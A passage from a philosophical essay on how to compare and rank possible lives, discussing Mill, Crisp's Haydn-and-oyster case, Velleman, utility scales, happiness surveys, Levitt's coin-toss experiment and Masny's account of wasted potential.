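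People disagree about these methods too. With the scores in the table, Robin should choose the university under the favourite theory, the shop under expected choiceworthiness and the school by the sea under the parliament. She could assign a level of confidence to each method and combine their results, but then she would need a method for combining methods, and people could disagree about that as well. This regress doesn't matter if every method leads to the same life. Otherwise she eventually has to use a method she hasn't justified against all its rivals. Some philosophers avoid the regress by arguing that what a person should do depends only on which standard is true, not on her confidence in each, but this doesn't help Robin choose when she doesn't know which standard is true.

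### The authority of a person's own standard

On one view, only Robin's standard counts. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that if people have a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, their own way of arranging their lives is best because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself. This differs from his view in *Utilitarianism*, under which experienced judges could outvote Robin about the value of surfing.

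Shand (2018), in *No Such Thing As the Good-Life*, goes further. He denies that there is one good life for people in general, or even for each individual. Robin may have several good lives open to her or, though it's unlikely, none. Whether a life is good for her depends on the values she has adopted, and Shand leaves open where those values come from. He compares a life to a work of art, which tiny changes can ruin. Details that nobody else would notice may make Robin's life satisfying, and she will discover many of them only by living, as people discover that they love music and don't care for football. So he thinks that others almost certainly can't plan a good life for her, and are likely to do harm if they try.

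Shand's claims are mostly about what other people can know, and many hedonists would agree with them. But he also has a general standard, because he defines a good life as a happy, meaningful and satisfying one. So do Cahn and Vitrano, whose *Reply to Loxterkamp* (2017) confirms their view that people live well if they act morally and find long-term satisfaction, whatever they pursue. Max Loxterkamp had argued that lives are better if they benefit society, like those of a charity worker or a philosopher of genius. Cahn and Vitrano's standard separates people who are living well from those who aren't, but it doesn't rank the people who are, which is why it treats Pat and Lee alike. If satisfaction matters, though, it still makes sense to ask whether Robin would be more satisfied in one life than in another, even if Cahn would not ask it.

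Ronald Dworkin gave the person more limited authority. Under his endorsement constraint, nothing makes a person's life better unless that person sees value in it. Forcing someone to go to church doesn't improve her life if she never comes to value worship, even if worship is valuable. Cahn and Vitrano accuse Dworkin of wavering, because he believed both in an objectively right way to live and in each person's responsibility to decide which lives are appropriate for them. The endorsement constraint shows how these beliefs can be compatible. Robin may be wrong about which life is valuable, but nobody can make her life better by overriding her judgement. The constraint gives her a veto, but it doesn't determine whether the scholar's life or the surfer's is better if she would endorse either one while leading it.

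It might help to count only a person's life goals, the aims she holds for their own sake, plans her life around and tries not to lose. That would exclude passing wants and let achievement count for one person and comfort for another. But many people have no aim of this kind, and others have several that conflict. A person's main goal may also be something other than her own well-being. If Robin devotes herself to reducing animal suffering, she may reach her goal and be worse off for it.

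Giving Robin the final say can therefore turn the disagreement into a conflict among her own values. Suppose she cares about understanding the world, about her family and about enjoying herself, and these values rank her lives as the objective list, the desire theory and hedonism respectively did in the table of votes. The rankings form the same circle, and telling her to use her own standard doesn't break it. If she had settled how much each value counts, she would have a best life by her own standard. Many people never settle this, and the account of informed wishes doesn't guarantee that they would if they knew more.

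Objectivists worry instead that a person's standard can itself be bad for her. Someone who is terrified of leaving home may plan her whole life around staying near it and sincerely endorse that plan. A friend might suspect that she chose it out of fear. Mill can reply that she lacks the experience his principle requires, but that reply doesn't apply to Rawls's grass counter, who understands his alternatives.

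Shand gives some reason to doubt people's verdicts on their own lives. He describes people who end up where their families wanted them and try to convince themselves that they belong there, because admitting otherwise would seem ungrateful. If people can do this, they don't always recognise a bad life when they are living one. And even a person who judges her own life correctly has no experience of the lives she didn't lead.

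## Haydn and the oyster: putting whole lives on one scale

Robin's three values pulled her towards different lives. A strict hedonist seems to avoid that problem, because she has only one value, pleasure, and can rank any two lives by subtracting each life's pain from its pleasure. In 1997 the philosopher Roger Crisp published a case that makes this way of ranking lives hard to accept, and he returned to it in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003).

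A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers it a choice of two. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who wrote wonderful music, won success and honour, was cheerful and died at 77. The other is the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn's life, so the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

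Suppose Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year, or 77,000 in all, and the oyster gets 0.01 units a year. After 7.7 million years the two totals are equal, and any longer oyster life is better than Haydn's. Different figures would only change how long this takes. If each year of the oyster's life is worth the same small amount, its total must eventually pass any finite sum.

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had already accepted a conclusion of this kind. *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut 2017) explains that he imagined a human life with a million years of love, knowledge and virtue, and still held that an "oyster-like" life would be better if it went on long enough. He has followers, and the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster", defends the same view. But if they are right and the angel sets no upper limit on the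 length of the oyster's life, the soul has no best life, just as Heathwood's chain of ever longer lives has none if it never stops.

### Higher pleasures

Mill answered this kind of objection by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration. One pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would not give up the first for any amount of the second. If Haydn's pleasures are higher than the oyster's in this sense, no number of extra years makes the oyster's life the better choice.

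Critics reply that Mill has to explain what makes the higher pleasures better. If they are just more pleasant, intensity and duration already account for the difference, and a long enough oyster life would again be better than Haydn's. If they are better because they are noble, then nobility seems to be good in its own right, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

Crisp thinks a hedonist can avoid this problem. Someone who drinks cold lemonade on a hot day enjoys its coolness and sweetness, so quality matters even to simple pleasures. If she has also just read *Pride and Prejudice*, she may say that she could never enjoy lemonade as much as the novel, however long the drink lasted, because she enjoyed the novel's wit and characterization. On this view, only her enjoyment adds to her well-being, and the book's qualities explain why she enjoys it so much more.

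The defence depends on what the judge wants. Crisp, like Parfit, measures enjoyment by how strongly a person wants an experience while having it. So he considers an angel who also gives the soul an intense desire for oyster pleasures, both now and throughout its life as an oyster. Crisp says the hedonist must then accept that the oyster's life would be better for the soul. He suggests this sounds wrong to us partly because we judge by our own preference for a life like Haydn's.

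Kraut isn't a hedonist, but he too puts the best human goods on a higher level than the oyster's pleasure. He compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers and is still a worse student than one who writes a few A papers. He thinks this ranking of goods needs no further explanation, because our experience of both kinds makes it self-evident. I doubt our experience is enough, since nobody has felt a mild pleasure for a million years.

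The comparison with grades has a weakness too. A grade measures how good a student is, which isn't a total. If the question were how much useful work each student had produced, a student with enough C papers might rank higher.

The larger problem appears when we run a chain like Heathwood's from Haydn's life down to the oyster's, making each life slightly less rich and much longer than the one before. If the extra years always make up for the loss, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. Anyone who rejects that result has to say that at some point in the chain, no number of extra years can make up for a slight loss. It is hard to believe that such a point lies between, say, a novel and a slightly less witty novel. A defender can call the boundary vague, as Broome does with the boundaries of "better", but must still accept that it exists.

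### A limit on mild pleasure

Another solution is to hold that the oyster's pleasure adds less and less value to its life over time. Kraut describes one version in which the pleasure stops being good for the oyster after a certain time, and another in which every year adds some value but the total never passes a limit.

Diminishing value alone doesn't stop the oyster from overtaking Haydn. If the second year is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total still grows without limit, and the oyster passes Haydn after a number of years that takes more than three million digits to write. The value has to shrink faster. If each year is worth 0.1 per cent less than the year before, starting from 0.01 units, even an endless oyster life adds up to only 10 units. The same rule lowers Haydn's total only from 77,000 to about 74,000, because he dies long before the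 losses build up.

This rule gives the answer most people want, but it also makes four days of Haydn's life better than an eternity of mild pleasure. The oyster's ten-thousandth year is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of its first, although it feels the same. A hedonist, who thinks only the feeling matters, can't easily explain the difference. If the rule covers pain as well, there is a limit to how bad an endless mild headache can be.

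### Lives that are more than sums

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) denies that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. Like Shafer-Landau, he compares a rising life with a declining one. In his example, one life goes from deprivation to a peaceful retirement and the other from a blissful childhood to misery. If well-being in the four quarters of a life scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, the total is 20 in either order, but Velleman thinks most people would call the rising life better. Cahn and Vitrano would not, but his argument requires only that the preference be reasonable, because it would make no sense if a life's value were just a sum.

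Someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of the well-being in it can say that people who prefer the rising life are assuming that adults feel success and misery more deeply than children do. Velleman doubts that they are assuming this. He adds that if lives were sums, a happy childhood would count as a gain whatever came later, and we could close a biography after a few chapters knowing that its subject was already "fifteen years to the good".

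The philosopher Michael Slote had suggested that goods count for more when they come late in life. Velleman answers with a politician who may have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties and knows nothing else about the two careers. The politician would probably be indifferent between them. He would care whether success came at the end of a long climb or just before a collapse, and whether he earned it or won the lottery and retired. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may lead to happiness with the same partner or to divorce and happiness with someone else. Each day might be just as good in both lives, but in the first the bad years were the foundation of the later happiness. Velleman concludes that the value of a life can't be calculated from the amounts and dates of its good moments, because any such formula would leave out how the events are related.

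Velleman assumes that a cow has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about a sequence of moments. He also thinks nothing can be good for a creature that can't care about it. A cow can therefore be well or badly off at a moment, but not over a period of time. If the same is true of the oyster, the angel's extra years are worth nothing to it. A serious drawback of this view is that it implies ten years of pain are no worse for the cow, taken as a whole, than ten years of comfort, even though every moment is worse.

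It also isn't clear that this helps the soul, which can care about how long its next life lasts. In a footnote, Velleman allows that a human life spent semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, with virtually no story, would be as good as the sum of its moments. A person's life in the bath could then keep getting better the longer it lasted. Velleman can still prefer Haydn, since he thinks some life stories have defects that no amount of momentary well-being can make up for. But then no amount of one good can match another, which brings back the problem of where the boundary lies.

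*Well-Being and Time*, a chapter that shares Velleman's title, instead holds that we should add up the good in a life and subtract the bad, and that the story of a life matters only where it affects the person's experience. A man who feels that his early struggles were worthwhile has an extra good experience, which the sum can include. The chapter also ranks some goods above others, so it gives up the single scale in a different way.

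If Velleman is right, someone comparing possible lives has to judge each as a whole, and her judgment may not match how well off she would be from moment to moment. He thinks a person has an interest in being well off at each time and a separate interest in having a good life, and that the second doesn't automatically override the first. A ranking of whole lives captures only the second interest.

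### Order, distance and zero

If a person knows exactly how each of her possible lives would go, she can find the best one just by ranking them. But real choices involve risk, and then a ranking may not be enough. Suppose the clarinettist can either join a law firm or try for an orchestra, with an even chance of success. The table shows one set of scores for her possible lives and two ways of rewriting them.

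| | Original scores | Doubled, plus 3 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 10 | 23 | 100 |
| Law firm | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Failed music career | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Even chance of orchestra or failure (average) | 5 | 13 | 50 |

All three columns put the lives in the same order, but the law firm is the better choice under the first two and the gamble is better under the third. She therefore needs to know the relative sizes of the gaps between the lives as well as their order, and an interval scale gives her both. Doubling every number and adding 3 keeps the proportions between the gaps, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, so her decision stays the same.

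The oyster sum also needs a true zero, because it compares lives of different lengths. If the zero point were 0.02 units too low, each of the oyster's years would actually be worth −0.01, and every extra year would make its life worse. Crisp suggests setting the zero by asking whether someone would prefer an experience to nothing. His unit would be a minute of experience preferred to nothing with a certain strength, but we would still need a way to measure that strength.

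### A scale built from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) how to derive an interval scale from preferences alone. Their method, used earlier to score a childless woman's outcomes by the gambles she found equally attractive, works for anyone whose preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, she finds some gamble between A and C exactly as attractive as getting B for certain. Independence means that replacing one prize in a lottery with another she likes equally well never changes how much she likes the lottery.

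Suppose the method gives law 0.8 and teaching 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone offers her an even chance of each. By independence, she can replace law with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome, and teaching with a 30 per cent chance of it. Half of 80 plus half of 30 is 55, so she values the gamble as much as a 55 per cent chance of the best outcome. Any gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the gamble's average utility, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

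Some of the views already discussed violate the conditions. If she can't rank law against music, her preferences are incomplete and the method can't be applied. Mill's higher pleasures seem to violate continuity. If no amount of mild pleasure can make up for Haydn's life, then a gamble between Haydn's life and a single year as an oyster is apparently better than a million years as an oyster, even if the chance of Haydn's life is only one in a billion. If that chance is zero, the gamble is worse, because it guarantees the single year. So no probability makes the two options equally good. The capped version avoids this problem. If Haydn's life is worth 77,000 units and the endless oyster's life is worth 10, then a 1 in 7,700 chance of Haydn's life, with a life worth nothing otherwise, is worth as much as the oyster's life.

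Even when all four conditions hold, the numbers may not measure well-being. People have preferences about other things, and a mother may take a gamble that is bad for her because it is good for her children. Attitudes to risk also affect the numbers. Suppose law is exactly halfway between failure and the orchestra in how good it is for the clarinettist. If she dislikes risk, she may turn down an even gamble and accept nothing less than a 70 per cent chance of the orchestra. Her utility for law is then 0.7, not 0.5. The economist John Harsanyi treated such numbers as measures of welfare, and Sen objected that nothing in the theorem requires this. Harsanyi's defenders can ask what "halfway" means if it doesn't show up in any choice. But someone who accepts Bentham's or Velleman's account of a good life can already explain it without mentioning gambles.

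### Choosing something other than happiness

Economists often use survey answers about happiness as a stand-in for utility. This assumes that people choose what they think will make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested the assumption on 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell. They considered pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed about six. Most respondents said both which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

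The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, though agreement ranged from well below half to over 95 per cent depending on the choice and how the researchers asked about it. Expected happiness predicted choices better than anything else they measured, but people departed from it systematically. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status all helped explain their choices, and people picked the better-paid option more often than they expected it to make them happier.

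In some of these departures, people may be giving up well-being for something else, such as their family's sake. Others may show that happiness is too narrow a measure of well-being, since an objective-list theorist would count purpose as part of a person's own good. The answers alone can't show which explanation applies. Agreement was lowest in scenarios designed to resemble the decisions students considered important in their own lives, which matters for ranking lives. But all the choices were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they have to live with the result.

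### A ladder to the best possible life

The Cantril ladder is a survey question directly about the best possible life. Respondents imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them at 0 and the best at 10, and say where they stand. The Gallup World Poll has collected more than 2.5 million answers since 2005, and the *World Happiness Report* uses them to rank countries.

The question lets respondents choose their own standard. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that if we take their judgements to settle how well their lives are going, we have adopted a desire theory that counts desires about one's life as a whole. Parfit turned to the same kind of desire in response to his drug case. Plant thinks this theory is the only one on which people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. It is therefore important that the question's wording doesn't impose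 a standard on them.

Researchers in Sweden tested the wording on 1,581 British adults in 2022. In February they randomly gave 329 people the usual ladder question and 361 people the same question without the ladder. In March another 891 people got one of three versions that dropped both the ladder and the words "bottom" and "top". One version asked about the best possible life, one about the happiest life and one about the most harmonious life. Everyone then described in a few words what the high end of the scale meant to them.

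With the ladder, 17.3 per cent of those words came from standard dictionaries of terms for power and money. The share was 11.3 per cent without the ladder and 7 per cent when "bottom" and "top" were also removed. When the question was about harmony, the share was about 5 per cent, and people wrote more about relationships and peace. The comparison between the two February groups is the most secure, because people were randomly assigned to see the ladder or not. The March groups were similar in age, sex and social status, but they answered a month later. Even with the ladder, most of the words had nothing to do with power or money, so the picture seems to shift people's idea of the best life without replacing it.

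The researchers also asked which level people would like to be at. Fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder chose 10, and their average was 8.39, compared with 8.87 for those who saw no ladder. In every version, more than half of the respondents chose a level below the maximum. This is puzzling, because 10 was supposed to be the best possible life *for them*. Perhaps they imagined a rich and powerful person's life and didn't want it, or thought that the best life would take too much from other people, or that nobody should expect to have it. The experiment didn't show why, but an 8 on the ladder can't always mean that someone is two steps short of the life they want.

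### Averages of happiness

The ladder's numbers also look more exact than they are. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, point out that people report happiness in ordered categories, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Two people who both say "very happy" may feel quite different amounts of happiness. In a Purdue University news release (2019), Bond said that these studies can't measure such differences in intensity.

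Suppose one group's answers fit a bell curve of happiness with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another group's fit a bell curve with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The first group seems happier. But the answers fit equally well if we stretch the scale by replacing each score *x* with *e* to the power *x*. Every individual stays in the same order, but the averages become about 4.5 and 6.9, so the second group is now happier. Stretching the top of the scale favors the more spread-out group. Bond and Lang show that the usual statistical methods can avoid such reversals only if the two groups are equally spread out. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, they repeated nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage and children, and found that none of them followed from the order of the answers alone.

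The criticism affects a prospective parent who relies on the average happiness of other parents, since stretching the scale differently could reverse the comparison. Someone who is certain how each of her possible lives would go and ranks them herself avoids this problem.

The economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied with evidence about behaviour in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022). Using about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia, they compared the numbers people gave for their feelings with what those people did next. People who gave lower numbers were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go into hospital. The relationship was roughly linear, so a fall from 8 to 7 went with about the same rise in departures as a fall from 5 to 4.

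This makes an extreme stretching of the scale less plausible, because people seem to use the numbers in an orderly way. But to conclude that the steps are equal in well-being, we must also assume that the chance of leaving rises evenly as well-being falls. It may not, since someone might put up with a slightly bad marriage for years and leave quickly once it became a little worse.

An interval scale also doesn't supply the zero needed to compare lives of different lengths. Some economists and charities measure wellbeing in WELLBYs, each equal to one point on a 0-to-10 life-satisfaction scale for one year, and add them up over time. If Haydn spent all 77 years at 8, his life would total 616. An oyster, if it could be rated at 1, would pass him after 616 years. But 0 on this scale is the worst possible life, which is probably well below the level at which a year adds nothing. If that level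 is 2, Haydn's total is 462 and the oyster loses a point every year, so the extra time the angel offers would make its life worse.

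## Levitt's coin tosses: comparing a life with the one not lived

However good the scale, a person can use it to rank her possible lives only if she knows how each would go, and she will live at most one. She can't find this out by comparing people who left their jobs with people who stayed, because the two groups probably differed before anyone left. The American economist Steven Levitt got around this problem by finding people who couldn't decide and using coin tosses to push them one way or the other.

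### The experiment

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website Levitt opened in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question from a list or wrote their own. They rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and could name a friend or relative who would also answer questions later. Then they tossed a virtual coin. In Levitt's shorthand, heads meant they should make the change within two months, and tails meant they should leave things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them two and six months after the toss.

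Over about a year, Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses. Of these, 2,186 were about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 415 about having a child. Others were about diets, tattoos and facial hair. He asked people outside the experiment to rate how important each question was, and used their ratings to separate the important decisions from the rest.

Two months later, 63 per cent of those who answered had followed the coin. About half would have matched it by chance, so the coin affected roughly 13 per cent of the decisions. On important questions, 56 per cent followed the coin, and heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Participants were poor at predicting their own behaviour. Among those who had been certain they would make the change, about 80 per cent did so after heads and fewer than half after tails.

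### The effect on happiness

Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change rated their happiness about one point higher than people who hadn't. This doesn't show that the change made them happier, because they were also younger, poorer and less often married, and probably differed in other ways Levitt couldn't observe. He therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they went on to do. Because the toss was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start.

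Levitt's figures imply that, on important questions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier after six months and 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the whole 0.24-point difference must come from the people it swayed. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives those people an average gain of about 2.15 points. Levitt calls the scale seven-point in some places and 10-point in another, but the average answer at six months was 7.06, which is possible only on the 10-point scale.

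The standard error was 0.65, so the gain could plausibly be anything from 0.9 to 3.4 points. After two months the estimate was only 0.55, and it was too imprecise to rule out no effect at all. Less important decisions had no clear effect on happiness at either time. Estimates for single decisions are much less certain:

| Decision | Effect on happiness after six months | Approximate 95 per cent range |
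|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 2.15 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quitting a job | 5.20 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Ending a relationship | 2.70 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Returning to education | 0.01 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Having a child | −0.45 | −3.0 to 2.1 |

The upper limit for quitting a job exceeds the largest possible gain on a scale from 1 to 10. The estimate for having a child is compatible with a large gain or a large loss, so it would not have helped Paul's prospective parent.

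### How far to trust it

Levitt recruited mainly through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, and his participants were mostly young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to consider letting a coin decide whether to leave a partner. He thinks they were much more likely to follow the coin than other people would. It is less clear whether they gained more from change than others would.

The six-month estimate uses data from 2,874 of roughly 8,000 tosses about important decisions. Many participants dropped out, and some others never received the second survey because the experiment ended first. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, so Levitt probably overestimates how many people the coin swayed.

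It would be a more serious problem for the happiness estimate if happy people replied more often after heads and unhappy people more often after tails. Levitt checked for this using the friends' reports and found no sign of it, but his six-month check covered only 478 people. The heads and tails groups differed by just a quarter of a point, so even a modest bias of this kind could account for much of the difference.

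The friends' reports also provide a check on the participants' own. Where both the participant and the friend answered after six months, participants who had made an important change were 1.3 points happier than the others by their own account and 1.4 points happier by their friends'. So the participants don't seem to have exaggerated, unless they also misled their friends. This supports the simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't. When Levitt used the friends' reports to check the effect of the coin itself, the results were too imprecise to be informative.

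Random tosses can't guarantee that the coin affected happiness only through people's decisions. In *Empirical Strategies in Economics*, Angrist (2022) distinguishes this more controversial assumption, called an exclusion restriction, from what random assignment does guarantee. Someone who got heads and stayed with her partner might feel that she had failed a test. Someone who got tails might resent having to wait. Because Levitt divides by 0.112, the estimate magnifies any such effect about nine times. If the toss itself made the tails group 0.1 points less happy than the heads group, that alone would add 0.9 to the estimated gain.

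According to standard economic theory, people who are truly undecided should on average be equally happy whichever option they take. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. But that conclusion follows only if they were trying to maximise their happiness, and Benjamin and colleagues found that people also choose for the sake of purpose, control and family. A man who stays in a dull job near his elderly parents may know that he would be happier elsewhere.

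### Why a perfect trial gives averages

In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from Oxford University Press, Levitt's rule of thumb is to choose change whenever you can't decide. This turns an average into advice for each person, which would be doubtful even if the experiment had been perfect.

Statisticians explain why in terms of *potential outcomes*, a framework associated with Donald Rubin. Let Y(1) be a woman's happiness if she leaves her job and Y(0) her happiness if she stays. The effect of leaving on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She will either leave or stay, so nobody can observe both numbers. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average of Y(1) from the people who leave and the average of Y(0) from those who stay. The difference between these averages is the average effect.

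Imagine a huge trial in which everyone follows the coin and answers honestly. Among those who stay, half end up at 4 and half at 7. Among those who leave, half end up at 5 and half at 8. The average gain from leaving is exactly 1, but two very different populations could produce these results:

| Population | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains slightly | 4 if they stay, 5 if they leave (+1) | 7 if they stay, 8 if they leave (+1) |
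| Some gain and others lose | 4 if they stay, 8 if they leave (+4) | 7 if they stay, 5 if they leave (−2) |

Everyone in the first population should leave, but half of the second should stay, and Levitt's rule would make that half worse off. More participants wouldn't help us tell the two populations apart, because the people who left have the same scores in both, and so do the people who stayed. The scores could show that leaving is better for everyone only if the least happy person who left was at least as happy as the happiest person who stayed.

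Information from before the toss can help show who gained and who lost. If people who were unhappy at the start gained 4 points and people who were happy lost 2, separate averages would show this. In an earlier version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) made this comparison for important decisions and found gains of 2.2 points for people who began with below-average happiness and 2.0 for the rest. The largest gap was between people earning more than $50,000 a year, who gained 3.1 points, and people earning less, who gained 0.6. These estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain even that gap. Each is also an average, so it could hide gains and losses within the group.

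### From the average to one person

To calculate the effect on one woman, we have to assume things that the trial can't establish. "Leaving" has to mean something specific, since leaving for a better job is different from leaving for none. Her outcome also mustn't depend on how many other people leave. Then we need some way to fill in the missing number, and there are three obvious ones:

- **The effect is the same for everyone.** Her own gain is then the average gain.
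- **Someone else is just like her.** If that person left while she stayed, his outcome can stand in for the one she didn't have.
- **She can try both.** The first attempt must not affect the second, and nothing else that matters may change in between.

The first assumption is reasonable for Lonnie's milk, because dehydration affects most people's bodies similarly. The third works for headache tablets but not for careers, because living one life changes how the next one feels, as Sobel's adviser would find. The second would require a double, which nobody has. A machine that predicted lives accurately could find people who resembled her more closely, but each of them would also have lived only one life.

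A participant can learn even less from Levitt's estimate about what she missed. It is an average for the people whose decisions the coin changed, and no participant can be sure she was one of them. A woman who got heads and left her job might have left anyway.

### Wasted potential

Unlived lives can help people choose. In *Wasted Potential* (2022), the philosopher Michal Masny argues that they also affect how good a person's actual life was for her. He discusses Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century. She came from a wealthy Parisian family, and her life was rich in relationships, pleasures and important achievements. But her parents tried to discourage her interest in mathematics, the École Polytechnique wouldn't admit her as a student, and other mathematicians regularly ignored her work. Masny finds her life both heartening and tragic, and doesn't think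 the two judgements cancel out.

On Masny's Dual Theory, how good a life is for someone depends on her well-being and on how far she realises her potential, meaning the highest well-being possible for her. Masny uses "well-being" for goods such as pleasure, friendship and achievement, so unrealised potential is a separate way a life can go badly for the person living it. Masny imagines that Sophie's sister Angelique had the same well-being as Sophie but no exceptional talent, and judges that Sophie's life was worse overall.

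Suppose both sisters had 70 units of well-being, but Sophie could have reached 100 and Angelique 75. If we subtract half of each shortfall, Sophie's life is worth 55 and Angelique's 67.5. But the subtraction doesn't change the ranking of Sophie's own possible lives. A life with well-being *W* is worth *W* − ½(100 − *W*), or 1.5*W* − 50, which rises with *W*. As long as her potential is the same in all of them, her best life is the one with the most well-being, whether or not Masny is right.

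If potential varies during a life, as Masny suggests when discussing a philosopher called Adam, it can change the ranking of one person's possible lives. Adam might write his best article straight after graduate school or near the end of his career, with the same total well-being either way. Masny prefers the late success, because an early masterpiece shows what Adam can already do and his weaker later work falls short of it. But an early masterpiece may be poor evidence of lasting ability, since Adam may have had only one idea that good.

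A critic can accept that Germain might have had a better life but deny that this made her actual life worse. Masny replies with a conversation overheard in a café. A mother says that her son Billy rarely leaves the house, hardly talks to anyone and has lately become a little attached to his brother. His life sounds mediocre. We then learn that Billy has a serious cognitive impairment and that this bond is probably as good as any he could form. Masny thinks Billy's life now seems less bad for him, although we know nothing new about his well-being.

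We may instead have changed our minds about whether anything has gone wrong. At first, Billy sounds like a teenager somebody should be helping. Once we know about his impairment, there is less to blame anyone for, but his days contain exactly what they did before. The same answer applies to Masny's example of Michael Jordan, who found it maddening to retire from the Chicago Bulls with six championships when he felt they could have won seven. Learning that a seventh was impossible might relieve him of that regret, but it wouldn't obviously make his career better.

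Masny also accepts that it would have been better for Germain to have been born with less talent, if her life had otherwise gone exactly as it did. Many people would count that against the theory.

### Which lives were open to Germain

To measure Germain's potential, Masny has to decide which of the lives she didn't live count. The well-being she could *easily* have had is too low a standard, because prejudice against women scientists was so entrenched that she couldn't easily have achieved more. What she believed possible is also too low, since people told her that women were incapable of excellence. So Masny uses the highest well-being a person could in fact have reached without any significant change to their constitution. This standard excludes a life in which Billy is born without his impairment, but includes one in which the École Polytechnique admits Germain.

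Those limits suit Masny's question, but it would be strange for an adviser to use them. Germain may have come close to the best life available to her if we hold French institutions fixed, and in that case she probably had no reason to regret her choices. She fell far short of the best life if we let the institutions vary. Both claims can be true because they concern different sets of lives. Masny mentions a similar alternative, on which context determines which possibilities are relevant, and notes that how good a person's life was would then depend on context too.

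Once we let circumstances vary, it is hard to know where to stop. Germain might also have had a better-funded academy, antibiotics and two hundred healthy years. By that standard, nearly everyone has wasted most of their potential. If her life could always have been longer and better, there is no best possible life to compare it with.

### How far back the lives can branch

The alternatives also have to be *her* lives. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that a person could not have had a different origin. On his view, Queen Elizabeth II might never have become queen, but she could not have been born to different parents. A child of other parents would have been another person, even if she had looked the same and reigned in the same way. If so, a person's possible lives cannot branch before the egg and sperm she came from met.

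This explains an assumption behind the case of Deborah, who could avoid having a child with cancer by waiting three months. A different egg and sperm would meet, so the healthy child would be someone else. The child who develops cancer can't say she would have been better off if her mother had waited. Whether Billy could have lived without his impairment depends on its cause. If an injury at birth caused it, he could have. If it came from the egg itself, the answer depends on whether the same egg could have lacked the defect, which Kripke's principle doesn't settle.

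A shared origin may also not be enough to make the comparison matter to anyone. If a family in Vienna had adopted Germain at birth, she would have had another language, other friends and perhaps no interest in mathematics. Kripke can say she would still have been Germain. But the adult Germain would have had almost nothing in common with that woman, and Pettigrew's rule for weighting selves would give her values little influence.

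Stating a starting point may be better than looking for the right one. Each later starting point removes some lives and adds none, so a person's best life counted from birth is at least as good as her best life counted from 18, which is at least as good as the best life still open to her at 40. If these three score 95, 80 and 70, she can regret what happened before she was 18 even if she has made no mistakes since. Only the lives still open at 40 can guide her next decision.

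### Best lives that exclude each other

Two people can each have a best life that rules out the other's. Suppose that two clarinettists want the only vacant place in an orchestra, and that each would score 10 with the place, 6 in law and 0 after failing. Either could get the place, so the orchestra life is available to each of them individually but not to both together.

Each person's best life is still defined, but the right advice for one depends on what the other does. If only one auditions, she gets the place, and the other does well enough in law. If an adviser tells both to pursue their best lives, each has an even chance of 10 or 0, for an average of 5, which is less than law would give them.

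The trial analysis had to assume that this dependence didn't exist. Levitt's participants were a tiny part of the labour market, so we can't tell from his results what would happen if every undecided worker followed his rule and started job hunting at once. A breakup also affects two people, and his surveys measured only the happiness of the one who had tossed the coin. The conflict is less severe for goods that people can share, such as friendship, and hardest to avoid when coming first is part of what makes a life best.

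### Whether there is a fact about the unlived life

All these comparisons assume that an unlived life would have gone in some particular way. Suppose the clarinettist joined the law firm and never auditioned. Whether she would have won the place may have depended on a juror's mood, a cracked reed or who else turned up. If some of those things were due to pure chance, perhaps there is no fact about whether she would have won.

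David Lewis held that if a coin nobody tossed could have landed either way, it is false that it would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. Robert Stalnaker held that it would have landed one way or the other, but that it can be indeterminate which. On both views, the woman's missing score has no definite value. Masny answers the worry that people know too little about other possible worlds by pointing out that they can't state their lifetime total of pleasure either, but this doesn't help if there is no definite score to know. Masny's own theory avoids the problem because potential depends on what could have happened, not on what would have happened.

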